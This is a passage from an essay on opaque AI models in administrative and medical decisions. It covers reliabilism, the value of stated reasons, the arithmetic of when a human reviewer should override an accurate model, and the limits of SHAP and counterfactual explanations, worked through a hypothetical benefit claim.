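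A run of correct answers is therefore not enough to show reliability, since luck could have produced it. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers verify a system by comparing its solutions with known ones, and validate it by comparing its results with experimental data.
- They analyse its robustness, which means checking whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some poor simplification in it.
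- They consider the record of success and failure of the methods that people used to design, code and run it.
- Experts in the field evaluate the system and approve or reject it.

Buijsman notes that a system that scored people's criminality from pictures of their faces might do well in an accuracy test and still fail the standard of computational reliabilism, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of crime. But they can reject the system only because they know that it uses faces. If the agency has no idea that its model depends on clinic codes and page counts, its experts can't object to them. That standard does not require a step-by-step account of the computation, but it seems to require a fair idea of what the output depends on. Durán and Jongsma nearly concede this. They say that their view does not require transparency, yet they later propose it as a further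 indicator and call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque system is reliable.

Their main complaint about transparency is that it only moves the problem from the opaque model to the tool that explains it. That tool is also a program its users usually can't follow, so they need some other reason to trust it. This is a fair complaint about software that adds an explanation afterwards, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough for Marsh to work through by hand.

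Reliability also depends on which cases we count. The agency's model is right on 95% of all claims, but perhaps on only 80% of the refusals it recommends. It may do even worse on claims involving back injuries, or on those from people with gaps in their treatment records. Dale could belong to all of these groups, and reliabilists have no agreed way to choose which group to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A narrower group gives a figure more relevant to her case, but the agency has fewer past cases from which to calculate it.

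A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. This is one reason why Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, does not treat opacity as bad in itself. He considers it a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

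Even a perfectly reliable output does not settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for a justified action, so doctors still have to deliberate, usually with the patient. In *Response to our reviewers*, they list as one of their critics' most common worries that reliability alone is not enough for trust.

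This supports the case for opaque systems in medicine, because a doctor with a reliable diagnosis must still compare treatments and consult the patient, and can explain the final choice in those terms. Marsh has much less left to decide. If he believes that Dale does not qualify, the rules require him to refuse, so the model's recommendation is almost the same as the decision.

### Other ways to get what interpretability is for

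Maya Krishnan, who defended opaque systems in 2020, asks what purposes people want interpretability to serve. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that there are other ways to solve the problems that make people want it. Buijsman discusses what she says about three purposes.

One purpose of an explanation is to justify relying on the output. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, argues that a system's reliability can provide that justification, and her argument has the same strengths and gaps as theirs.

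Another purpose is to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that an auditor can find bias by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, and that developers can then use existing techniques to reduce it, without knowing how the system works. This is a good answer for the system as a whole, as the comparison of selection rates in hiring shows. But Dale may be complaining that her ethnicity changed the outcome of her claim. Statistics can be evidence for or against that, but they can't settle it. The agency also can't tell from them whether a gap between groups comes from the clinic codes, the old decisions in the system's training data or a real difference that the auditor failed to measure, and each calls for a different response.

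The third purpose is to reconcile human and machine judgements when they conflict. Krishnan suggests that a person can do this without interpretability if she knows which features the system considered. This sometimes works. If Marsh has just learned from Dale's surgeon that an operation failed last week, he knows that the model did not have this information, so he can safely give its recommendation less weight. But if he and the model have the same file and disagree, a list of the inputs does not help him, because he already knows them. He needs to know whether the model has responded to something that he overlooked or to something that should not count. Buijsman also doubts Krishnan's solution because, in experiments, telling people how important each feature was has done little to improve their decisions.

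### Accurate models and accurate decisions

Buijsman replies to London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma by arguing from their own assumptions. He reads them as implicitly holding that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. John Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice and used criminal trials as an example. Trials sometimes convict innocent people, but a trial procedure can still be just if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent.

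Buijsman argues that if outcomes are what matter, we have to measure the outcomes of the whole procedure, of which the model is only a part. An official decides whether to follow the model, and an appeal or investigation may later correct the result.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that officials review every recommendation of a model that is right 95% of the time. They accept 90% of its correct recommendations and overturn 40% of its wrong ones. Since an official can only allow or refuse a claim, overturning a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. The share of correct decisions is then

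0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875,

or 87.5%, which is well below the model's own accuracy. To do better than the model, officials have to rescue more decisions than they spoil. If they catch 40% of the mistakes, they gain two percentage points, and they lose this gain once they overturn more than about 2% of the correct recommendations. With a more accurate model there are fewer mistakes to catch and more good recommendations to spoil, so officials need to be even better at telling which is which. An accuracy figure can't help them with that, because it is the same for every case.

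There is substantial evidence that people rely badly on AI. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people whose AI adviser was right 86% of the time did no better than people without one. He admits that existing explanation tools have mostly not solved this problem, but he thinks this is because they fail to make the systems understandable. His case for explanations depends partly on a guess that people would not bother to give each other reasons if doing so did not improve decisions. That is plausible, but reasons also make people accept decisions, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warned, and the practice could have survived just because of that.

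Someone who cares only about outcomes could easily argue that if Marsh lowers accuracy from 95% to 87.5%, the agency should remove officials like him from the process. Buijsman notes that laws commonly require human oversight of high-risk systems, but a critic could reply that the law should change. His point about correcting errors is harder to answer, because it applies even to a fully automatic system.

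Some errors are easy to contest without an explanation of the output. If Dale can see her data, she can point out that a hospital letter is missing. But she may accept every fact in the file and dispute what the agency inferred from it, which requires knowing what the inference was. Some researchers have proposed letting people suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal, which a computer could test against the system's own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's current line is. Even if Dale could point to another model that would have accepted her claim, she would still have to show why that model is better.

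An agency also has to find out why a mistake happened if it wants to prevent the next one. The cause is occasionally obvious, as when Tesla's driving software classified the full moon as an amber traffic light, but most errors are subtler. A human official who misreads medical reports affects only the claims he handles, whereas a model with the same fault would repeat it for every claimant with that kind of report until somebody identified it. Buijsman concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to change a learned model except retrain it on different data. Knowing why the mistake happened still helps them choose that data.

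Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results after we count the bad reliance and the uncorrected mistakes, there is no argument from outcomes against using it instead of a less accurate procedure that people can explain. An opponent would then have to appeal to autonomy, legitimacy or other considerations that do not depend on results. Buijsman accepts those considerations too, and for both kinds of reason he would rather give opaque systems work that is further from the final decision.

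So London and Buijsman disagree less than they first appear to. London wants a prospective trial that compares patients' health with and without the system, and the results of such a trial depend on how doctors rely on the model as well as on how accurate it is. The benefit agency could run an equivalent trial by letting some offices use the model and others not, then comparing the final decisions after appeals. An agency that has only tested its model on old files has not met either philosopher's standard.

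### Do people know their own reasons?

Defenders of opaque systems often ask why a machine's decisions should have to be explainable when people can't explain their own. John Zerilli and colleagues developed this objection in 2018. They support a right to an explanation, but they think many proposals require an account of the inner process that led to a machine's conclusion, which nobody requires of judges.

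They illustrate this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between levels of explanation. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we can explain it by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. We could in principle describe her brain states instead, but that would be useless to anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in. We accept explanations of the first kind from officials, so we should accept similar ones from machines. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that night driving raised her premium, and how much less she would have to drive at night to lower it. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake and should usually be the same for people and machines.

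Those who would accept high accuracy in place of reasons can find plenty of support in legal practice. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses were credible, and judges may decide what outcome is fair before they look for a precedent to support it. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are accountable for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work.

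Psychological experiments cast further doubt on people's explanations of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many of these experiments in 1977 in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own studies, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everybody denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own choices often have no access to the causes and rely instead on common beliefs about what would plausibly influence such a choice.

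Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but on three he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the switch immediately on only 13% of the switched trials. Including suspicions reported afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. Those who missed the switch explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only that face had.

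In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before discussing the answers with them. About 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

These experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false, but not that officials' explanations usually are. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which people had little basis for a reason, such as choosing between identical stockings or stating a quick preference between two strangers. The study of moral opinions is more worrying, because people may care about their moral opinions. But none of the participants was applying a written rule to a file that both they and the questioner could consult, which is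 what Marsh is supposed to do.

### What a stated reason is good for

If Marsh writes that he refused Dale because a doctor found her able to do seated work for a full day, he may be wrong about what influenced him, but the tribunal can still check whether the doctor said this, how old the report is and whether the statute makes it relevant. Buijsman makes the more general point that other people can judge an imperfect explanation when they decide whether to agree with it. For this purpose the stated reason serves as a justification, which can be sound even if its author was also tired or prejudiced.

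The stated reason also commits Marsh to treating similar claims alike. If seated work is his reason for refusing Dale, he must refuse the next claimant with the same finding or point to a relevant difference. If he does neither, his two decisions are evidence against him. The tribunal can also question him, for example about a later report in which a specialist disagreed, and it will probably find out if he has never seen the report. A paragraph that software attached to the recommendation gives the tribunal something to check. But it does not commit anyone unless Marsh or the agency adopts it, and it does not ensure that the model will treat the next similar claim the same way.

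Zerilli and colleagues have some grounds for doubting these safeguards. They cite a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. People often gave way if the request contained the word "because", even when the only reason given was that the person had to make copies. This worked when the person wanted to make five copies. When the person wanted to make 20, an empty reason worked no better than none, but a real one helped. People seem to examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, which is somewhat reassuring if the reviewer has time to do so.

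The more serious problem is that officials can learn to write reasons that survive review. Caputo (2026) observes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that records make experts accountable for what they say they did rather than for what they did. Marsh could let the model decide and then search Dale's file for a sentence that supports a refusal. If the sentence were accurate and relevant, his reason would pass all the checks above. The tribunal could assess his justification, but it would not learn that he had ignored opposing evidence unless somebody raised it.

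The charge of a double standard is therefore partly right. It is unfair to reject a model merely because nobody can trace every step of its computation, since nobody can trace every step of Marsh's thinking either. If Dale alleges hidden prejudice, Marsh's sincere denial is weak evidence, and the tribunal may need to look for patterns in his decisions, as it would with a model's. But we ask officials for grounds that other people can test and that the officials will have to stand by later. An output with an accuracy figure does not provide such grounds, so requiring more than accuracy does not hold the machine to a higher standard than the official.

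### Could a model become easier to inspect than an official?

Zerilli and colleagues allow for an exception if machines could do much better than people in some respect. It might then be fair to require them to do so. They did not apply this exception to transparency because they knew of nobody who had argued that machines had more potential for it than people, but Caputo now makes that argument.

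Caputo argues that much of administrative law exists because courts could not verify how officials had really reasoned, so they required records, stated reasons and responses to objections as a substitute. AI systems can't reliably report on themselves either, but researchers can measure what happens inside them. Interpretability research tries to find out which internal features become active for a given input and how information moves through the network. Caputo suggests that if this research succeeds, investigators might find a pattern that indicates a pretext, or confirm that a system really considered an alternative that a member of the public had proposed. A court could then check that competent people had carried out this analysis, much as it now checks that an agency has done the appropriate scientific work.

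Caputo calls this possibility speculative. Current techniques give limited insight into large models, and researchers still dispute when the resulting interpretations are meaningful. He also says his wider proposal fails if the resources needed to check systems grow at least as fast as the systems' complexity, because the audits he recommends would then just add another layer of procedure. He doesn't think inspection would remove the need for procedures that let the public take part or that force officials to deliberate.

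Even without better interpretability, the agency can run Dale's claim through the model again with a different clinic code and see whether the recommendation changes. This is an advantage over Marsh, who can't decide the claim again as if he had never seen it. Caputo recommends tests of this sort, in which investigators compare an account of what drove a decision with the system's behaviour in similar cases. The results are partial, because a model may respond to combinations of factors that no one thought to vary, but they don't depend on anybody's honesty or memory.

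If Marsh could inspect the system completely and found that its recommendation depended on the clinic code, he would have no reason to refuse Dale. If he found that it depended on the doctor's report about seated work, he would know what to look up in her file, but he would still have to read the report and decide whether the doctor was right.

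## What can a reviewer do with a decision that comes without reasons?

Nobody can yet inspect a large model that completely, so Marsh has to review Dale's claim with only her file, the recommendation and an accuracy figure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things, drawn from earlier work, that an effective overseer needs: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Marsh can overturn the refusal, and we can assume that he is conscientious, but he may have no way of knowing when to overturn it.

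### Overruling a model that is usually right

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from any real agency. The model is right about 95% of claims. Marsh, working alone at his usual speed, would be right about 80%. Their errors are independent, so Marsh is no more likely to go wrong on a claim that the model gets wrong than on any other. If officials like him review 10,000 recommendations, the results look like this:

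| | Marsh right | Marsh wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Model wrong | 400 | 100 |

Marsh and the model disagree about 2,300 claims. There are only two possible answers, so one of them must be right each time, and the chance that it is the model is

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83,

or about 83%. If Marsh wants as few errors as possible, he should therefore never override the model. Following his own opinion every time would bring accuracy down to 80%. Never overriding keeps it at 95%, but the agency would have had that without him. His review takes time and changes nothing, although his signature may make him the one who takes the blame.

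A more accurate model makes this problem worse. If the model were right 99% of the time, it would be right in about 96% of its disagreements with Marsh. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the general point that people build many AI systems to get decisions that are in some way better than human experts' decisions, and then ask human experts to oversee them.

The advice never to override assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the agency thinks refusing a genuine claim is five times as bad as paying one that doesn't qualify. Then a 17% chance that the model has wrongly refused Dale outweighs an 83% chance that it was right, and Marsh should overturn every refusal he disagrees with. He would make more mistakes, but they would be less serious. The agency could apply the same preference without him by raising the model's threshold for recommending refusal.

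### When reasons would help

Now let the model give reasons, and let Marsh overturn a recommendation whenever its reasons look bad to him. The reasons expose a share *d* of the model's errors. They also raise false alarms in a share *f* of its correct outputs. Marsh leaves the unexposed errors in place and adds new ones by overturning good recommendations, so the error rate becomes

0.05(1 − *d*) + 0.95*f*.

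If a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who sees no reasons and accepts every decision has an error rate of 0.05. Suppose a reviewer who does see reasons rejects a decision whenever they look bad, which happens for a fraction *d* of wrong decisions and a fraction *f* of right ones. Reasons then reduce errors only if the share of decisions wrongly rejected, 0.95*f*, is smaller than the share correctly rejected, 0.05*d*. The reasons must therefore look bad more than 19 times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right.

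If *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.01, Marsh catches 300 of the 500 errors and wrongly changes 95 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. That leaves 295 errors, and accuracy rises to about 97%. If *f* is 0.04, he wrongly changes 380 correct recommendations, and accuracy falls to about 94%, which is worse than if he had never seen the reasons.

Marsh's unaided opinion fails the same test. It differs from the model's decision in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong and 20% of the cases it gets right, a ratio of only 4.

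The threshold of 19 is the odds that the model is right, 95 to 5. It would be 99 for a model that is right 99% of the time and 4 for one that is right 80% of the time. Psychologists have known a version of this problem since Meehl and Rosen published *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* in 1955. To be worth using, a psychological test has to produce more correct decisions than people could reach from the base rates alone, meaning how common each condition is. Meehl and Rosen complained that researchers virtually never reported those rates.

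*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong. In those terms, *d* is a hit rate and *f* is a false-alarm rate. A cue that appears as often in good outputs as in bad ones doesn't help an overseer tell them apart, however easy it is to notice.

Reasons help Marsh catch errors only if they look different when the decision is wrong than when it is right. Being clear or convincing is not enough. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people rated two kinds of explanation for why a model had classified online reviews as fake or genuine. They rated explanations written by a language model higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness, among other things. These ratings measure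 how the explanations seemed to people, and an explanation could score well on all of them while being just as persuasive when the model was wrong.

### Reasons that Marsh can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves someone's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI system predicts whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution may take extremely long to find but is quick to check. For this purpose, the explanation doesn't need to be faithful to how the system found the path, because that doesn't affect whether the path works.

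The check can only confirm an answer, because if the drawn path crosses a wall, there may still be another path that doesn't. It is also less useful if the system has to say which of three exits is nearest. A valid path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

Benefit decisions can be like either version of the maze. If a statute excludes anyone with savings above a limit, a single bank statement may be enough to verify a refusal. But no single document verifies that Dale can work. If the model cites a doctor's finding that she can do seated work for a full day, Marsh can confirm that the finding is in the file, but a later report in the same file may contradict it, so he would need to see the strongest evidence both for and against her being able to work.

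Most explanations that researchers have tested describe which inputs influenced the output, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why these rarely help. The system may be wrong for a plausible reason, so nothing alerts the reviewer, which keeps *d* low. It may also be right for a bad reason, which raises *f*. If Marsh learns that the model relied on the code of Dale's clinic, he has good reason to distrust the recommendation, but Dale may still not qualify. Granting the claim because of the explanation could turn a correct result into an error, and if he works the claim out for himself, the explanation has saved him no time. In the earlier experiments that Fok and Weld tabulate, only explanations that allowed verification clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone.

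The calculation counts such a warning as a false alarm because it measures only outcomes. An agency that has to defend its reasons would still want the warning.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the claim that useful explanations must be verifiable. They value an explanation by how much it improves the expected quality of a decision. They prove that if software computes an explanation from the facts of a case and the model's prediction, it adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it can only repeat or blur that information. Marsh, unlike the ideal decision-maker, doesn't know how every combination of facts bears on the right answer, so an explanation can help him by leading him to facts in the file that he would have missed or misjudged. Even a general warning that the model is unreliable, which wouldn't help him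 verify anything about Dale, might help by making him rely more on his own knowledge.

Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can be useful without proving the answer, and the condition on *d* and *f* doesn't require proof either. But when a model is right 95% of the time, Marsh should reverse a recommendation because of a hint only if the hint discriminates extremely well, with a ratio of *d* to *f* above 19. Verification is the most obvious way to reach that ratio. A weaker hint may still be a good reason to open a particular report.

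A better hint might highlight the information that a model has and a person lacks. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that one of their models could use information that people could not interpret. That model's prediction reduced people's average error by about 6 percentage points, and adding SHAP, a common method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, did no better. When the researchers also highlighted the features through which the model supplied information missing from people's own estimates, the reduction was 6.9 points. They had built the missing information into the task, so this is a proof of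 concept rather than evidence about benefit offices.

### When overriding makes sense

The advice never to override holds only if Marsh cannot tell one disagreement from another. When he has information that the model lacked, such as the surgeon's news about Dale's failed operation, his 80% accuracy across all claims is a poor guide to how likely he is to be right about this one.

A reviewer can know things that the algorithm does not even if he is less accurate overall, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose looking at cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart. If an expert's opinions still help distinguish cases with different outcomes, the expert is using information that the algorithm lacks, and an agency can identify in advance the kinds of case in which to ask for it. Guo and colleagues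 compared radiologists' reports with the predictions of five models that read chest X-rays, and found that each added useful information to the other.

More information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average, a result that *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) relies on, but it can hurt real ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which the worse performers were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct before trial. The sample is small, but the study suggests that private information helps only reviewers who can tell which of it matters. People also tend to blend their own judgement with an algorithm's, according to research cited in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), and so rely too much on the algorithm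 when their own insight is worth more.

Marsh's errors may also not be independent of the model's, but however they are related, the model is right in at least 80% of their disagreements. If the two never go wrong on the same claim, they disagree about 2,500 claims and the model is right about 2,000 of them. If Marsh gets wrong every claim that the model gets wrong, the model is right whenever they disagree. Marsh can therefore improve on the model's decisions only if he can tell which disagreements he is right about.

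The reviewer can't rely on his confidence alone to decide when to override the model, because he doesn't know how often he is right when he feels sure and the model disagrees. Suppose he is right about 98% of all the claims he feels sure about. If his errors and the model's were independent, he would be right in about 72% of the disagreements in which he felt sure, and should override the model in those. But the errors may not be independent. For example, he may feel sure whenever there is a clear letter from a doctor, and the model may disagree mainly when the letter is out of date.

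Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining two parties' predictions, such as going with whoever is more confident, will in some settings do worse than the less accurate party alone. This holds even if each party's confidence is accurate, so that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. The exception is a rule that always defers to the same party unless the other is completely certain. Without a record of who tends to be right when Marsh and the model disagree, Marsh can safely override only obvious errors, such as an assessment of the wrong person's records.

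Dependence also makes agreement less reassuring. If their errors were independent, Marsh and the model would be right in almost 99% of the claims they agreed about. But if both relied on the same doctor's letter, he would be counting one piece of evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Whether advice helps them depends on overlap, the share of the AI system's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, they still benefit from the system's advice. When it is high, advice never gives the best result, and the person should decide alone until the system is good enough to replace them. Marsh reads the same file as the model, so the high-overlap result probably applies to him unless he learns to allow for the information they share.

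He could also decide the claim himself from scratch. At his usual speed he would still be only 80% accurate, so to do better he would have to study the file much more thoroughly. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, objects that if there were enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own, nobody would need the automation.

An agency could avoid restudying every file by sending only the 2,300 disagreements to senior assessors. If they always reached the right answer, they would correct 400 of the model's 500 errors, and accuracy would rise to 99%. Marsh's disagreements are useful here even though he is usually wrong, because a false alarm takes up an assessor's time but doesn't overturn a correct decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) suggests saving more time by asking people to judge only selected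 factors in a case. The method favours factors where a human judgement would help predict the result and where the AI system leaves the most uncertainty about what that judgement would be. In a retrospective test on existing reviews, human judgements of three factors gave predictions as good as judgements of all ten.

### What Marsh can check without reasons

Some useful checks require no account of how the model reached its output:

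- Marsh can compare the data the model received with Dale's file. If a hospital letter is missing or the records belong to another patient, he has grounds to reject the recommendation however accurate the model usually is.
- He can ask whether the agency tested the model on claims like hers. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.
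- He can look up how often the model has been wrong about similar claims.
- He or an auditor can compare the model's current accuracy with what its developer promised, and its results across groups.

The error rate for similar claims can change whether a reviewer should override the model. In the earlier example, the model was right about only 80% of the refusals it recommended. If Marsh is also right about 80% of those claims, and their errors are independent, each is right in half of their disagreements. If the model is right about only 70% of refusals that involve back injuries, Marsh is right in 63% of the disagreements and should override it whenever he disagrees. The threshold for reasons to improve decisions is also lower among refusals, at 4. With *d* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.04, reasons made decisions worse across all claims, but among refusals they would reduce errors from 20% to about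 11%.

Group comparisons are harder to use in a single office. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may fall short of a minimum set by the developer, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Someone still has to judge whether the difference reflects unfairness. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that flags potentially unfair outputs for reviewers to examine.

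Dale's claim could pass all these checks and still be wrongly refused. Suppose one doctor says she can do seated work for a full day and a specialist says she can't sit for more than an hour. Marsh can confirm that the model received both reports, but he can't tell how it weighed them. Rerunning the claim without the specialist's report might show that the report affected the decision, but not that the model gave it enough weight.

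Marsh also cannot check which rule the model applied. The test in the statute is whether Dale can work for a full day, but the officials who decided the old claims may have refused anyone who could manage a few hours. A model trained on their decisions would have learned their rule, and if the senior assessors applied the same rule, the model's accuracy figure would not reveal the mistake. Marsh has to weigh the two reports himself to find out whether the refusal is right under the statute.

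## What do explanation tools reveal about an opaque model?

Marsh could not find out how the model weighed Dale's two medical reports, or which rule it had learned from the old claims. Developers have written tools to answer such questions about a trained model. The most common tools feed the model many altered inputs, record the outputs and use them to compute an explanation of one decision, so they work on almost any model, however opaque. Feature attributions divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations identify a change that would have reversed the result.

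### Dividing a score among the inputs

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on two facts, whether they have a low income and whether they are in arrears on other debts. It refuses anyone who scores above 0.35. It could use either of two models:

| The applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| low income only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| arrears only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

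An applicant with a low income and arrears scores 0.80 on both models, so the lender refuses her. She asks how much each fact contributed to her score. The answer depends on the starting point. In model A, a low income adds 0.10 to the score of someone without arrears but 0.50 to the score of someone with arrears.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the facts could come in. Their method is SHAP, and for model A it works like this:

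- If low income comes first, it adds 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20), and arrears then add 0.60 (from 0.20 to 0.80).
- If arrears come first, they add 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30), and low income then adds 0.50 (from 0.30 to 0.80).
- On average, low income adds 0.30 and arrears add 0.40.

The two shares sum to 0.70, which is the gap between her score and that of an applicant with neither problem. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed. These shares are called Shapley values. For a model with *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

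φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when we know only the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half.

Unlike this example, real tools rarely compare an applicant with only one other person. To work out *v*(*S*), they fill in the unknown inputs with values from many other people's records and average the resulting scores. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample. The most widely used version also chooses values for the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. It might give a 24-year-old thirty years of contributions from someone else's record,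 and the attribution would then depend partly on how the model scores impossible combinations of inputs.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, one for each input, only Shapley values have three properties. The shares account for the whole output. An absent input gets no share. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall. These are sensible requirements for dividing credit, but none of them concerns what would happen if the applicant changed something about herself.

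### Opposite advice from the same explanation

In model B, low income adds 0.30 and arrears add 0.40, whichever is added first. The attributions are therefore 0.30 and 0.40, the same as in model A. But if the applicant clears her arrears, her score falls to 0.20 in model A, and the lender accepts her, while in model B it falls only to 0.40, and the lender refuses her again. An adviser who has only the attributions can't tell her whether clearing her arrears would get her the loan.

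Together with the scores for neither problem and for both, the attributions imply that an applicant with only arrears scores exactly 0.10 more than one with only a low income. But they don't determine the two scores, which could be 0.30 and 0.20, 0.50 and 0.40, or many other pairs. In model A, the two problems together are much worse than the sum of their separate effects, while in model B the effects add up. Averaging over the orders removes this difference, which is what the applicant needs to know.

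This problem extends beyond small tables. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study SHAP and other methods whose attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. They prove that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, such attributions may be no better than random guessing for working out how the output responds to a change in an input. This is because the class always contains models that share an attribution but behave completely differently near the case in question. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that every use of SHAP fails. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets, and simpler methods often did better.

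A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising an input raises the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the input is irrelevant. Suppose a third model scores the four kinds of applicant at 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20, in the order of the table. Perhaps it learned from records in which people with a low income and arrears were usually on a supervised repayment plan. Low income adds 0.30 if it is added first and subtracts 0.30 if it is added second, so its attribution is zero. Yet if an applicant with both problems gets a better job, her score rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and she loses the loan.

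People do draw this mistaken inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly with the relevant inputs changed. The lender could answer the applicant's question by scoring her again without the arrears.

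### Changes that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a test. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), introduced the term and the method. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it and learn what to change next time, without anyone having to follow the computation. The EU's highest court has since said that such information may suffice.

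Counterfactuals distinguish the lender's two models. The applicant would learn that either clearing the arrears or raising her income would be enough under model A, but that she has to do both under model B.

But they miss other differences. Imagine a model that ignores income and scores everyone with arrears at 0.80 and everyone else at 0.10. Under both this model and model A, the applicant could be told that she would have got the loan if she had had no arrears. Yet her low income was also necessary for the refusal in model A, while it played no part in the new model. SHAP would show this difference, because for the new model it would give income a share of zero and arrears the whole 0.70.

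With two yes-or-no inputs, the lender can try every combination. With many inputs, a program has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input *x*′ that makes this quantity small:

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the original input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered one and *y*′ is the score we want. The first term penalises missing that score, and *d* penalises moving far from the real case. The program gradually raises λ, which increases the penalty for a miss, until the score is close enough. Starting from several random points gives different answers, which can be useful if the person can't act on the first.

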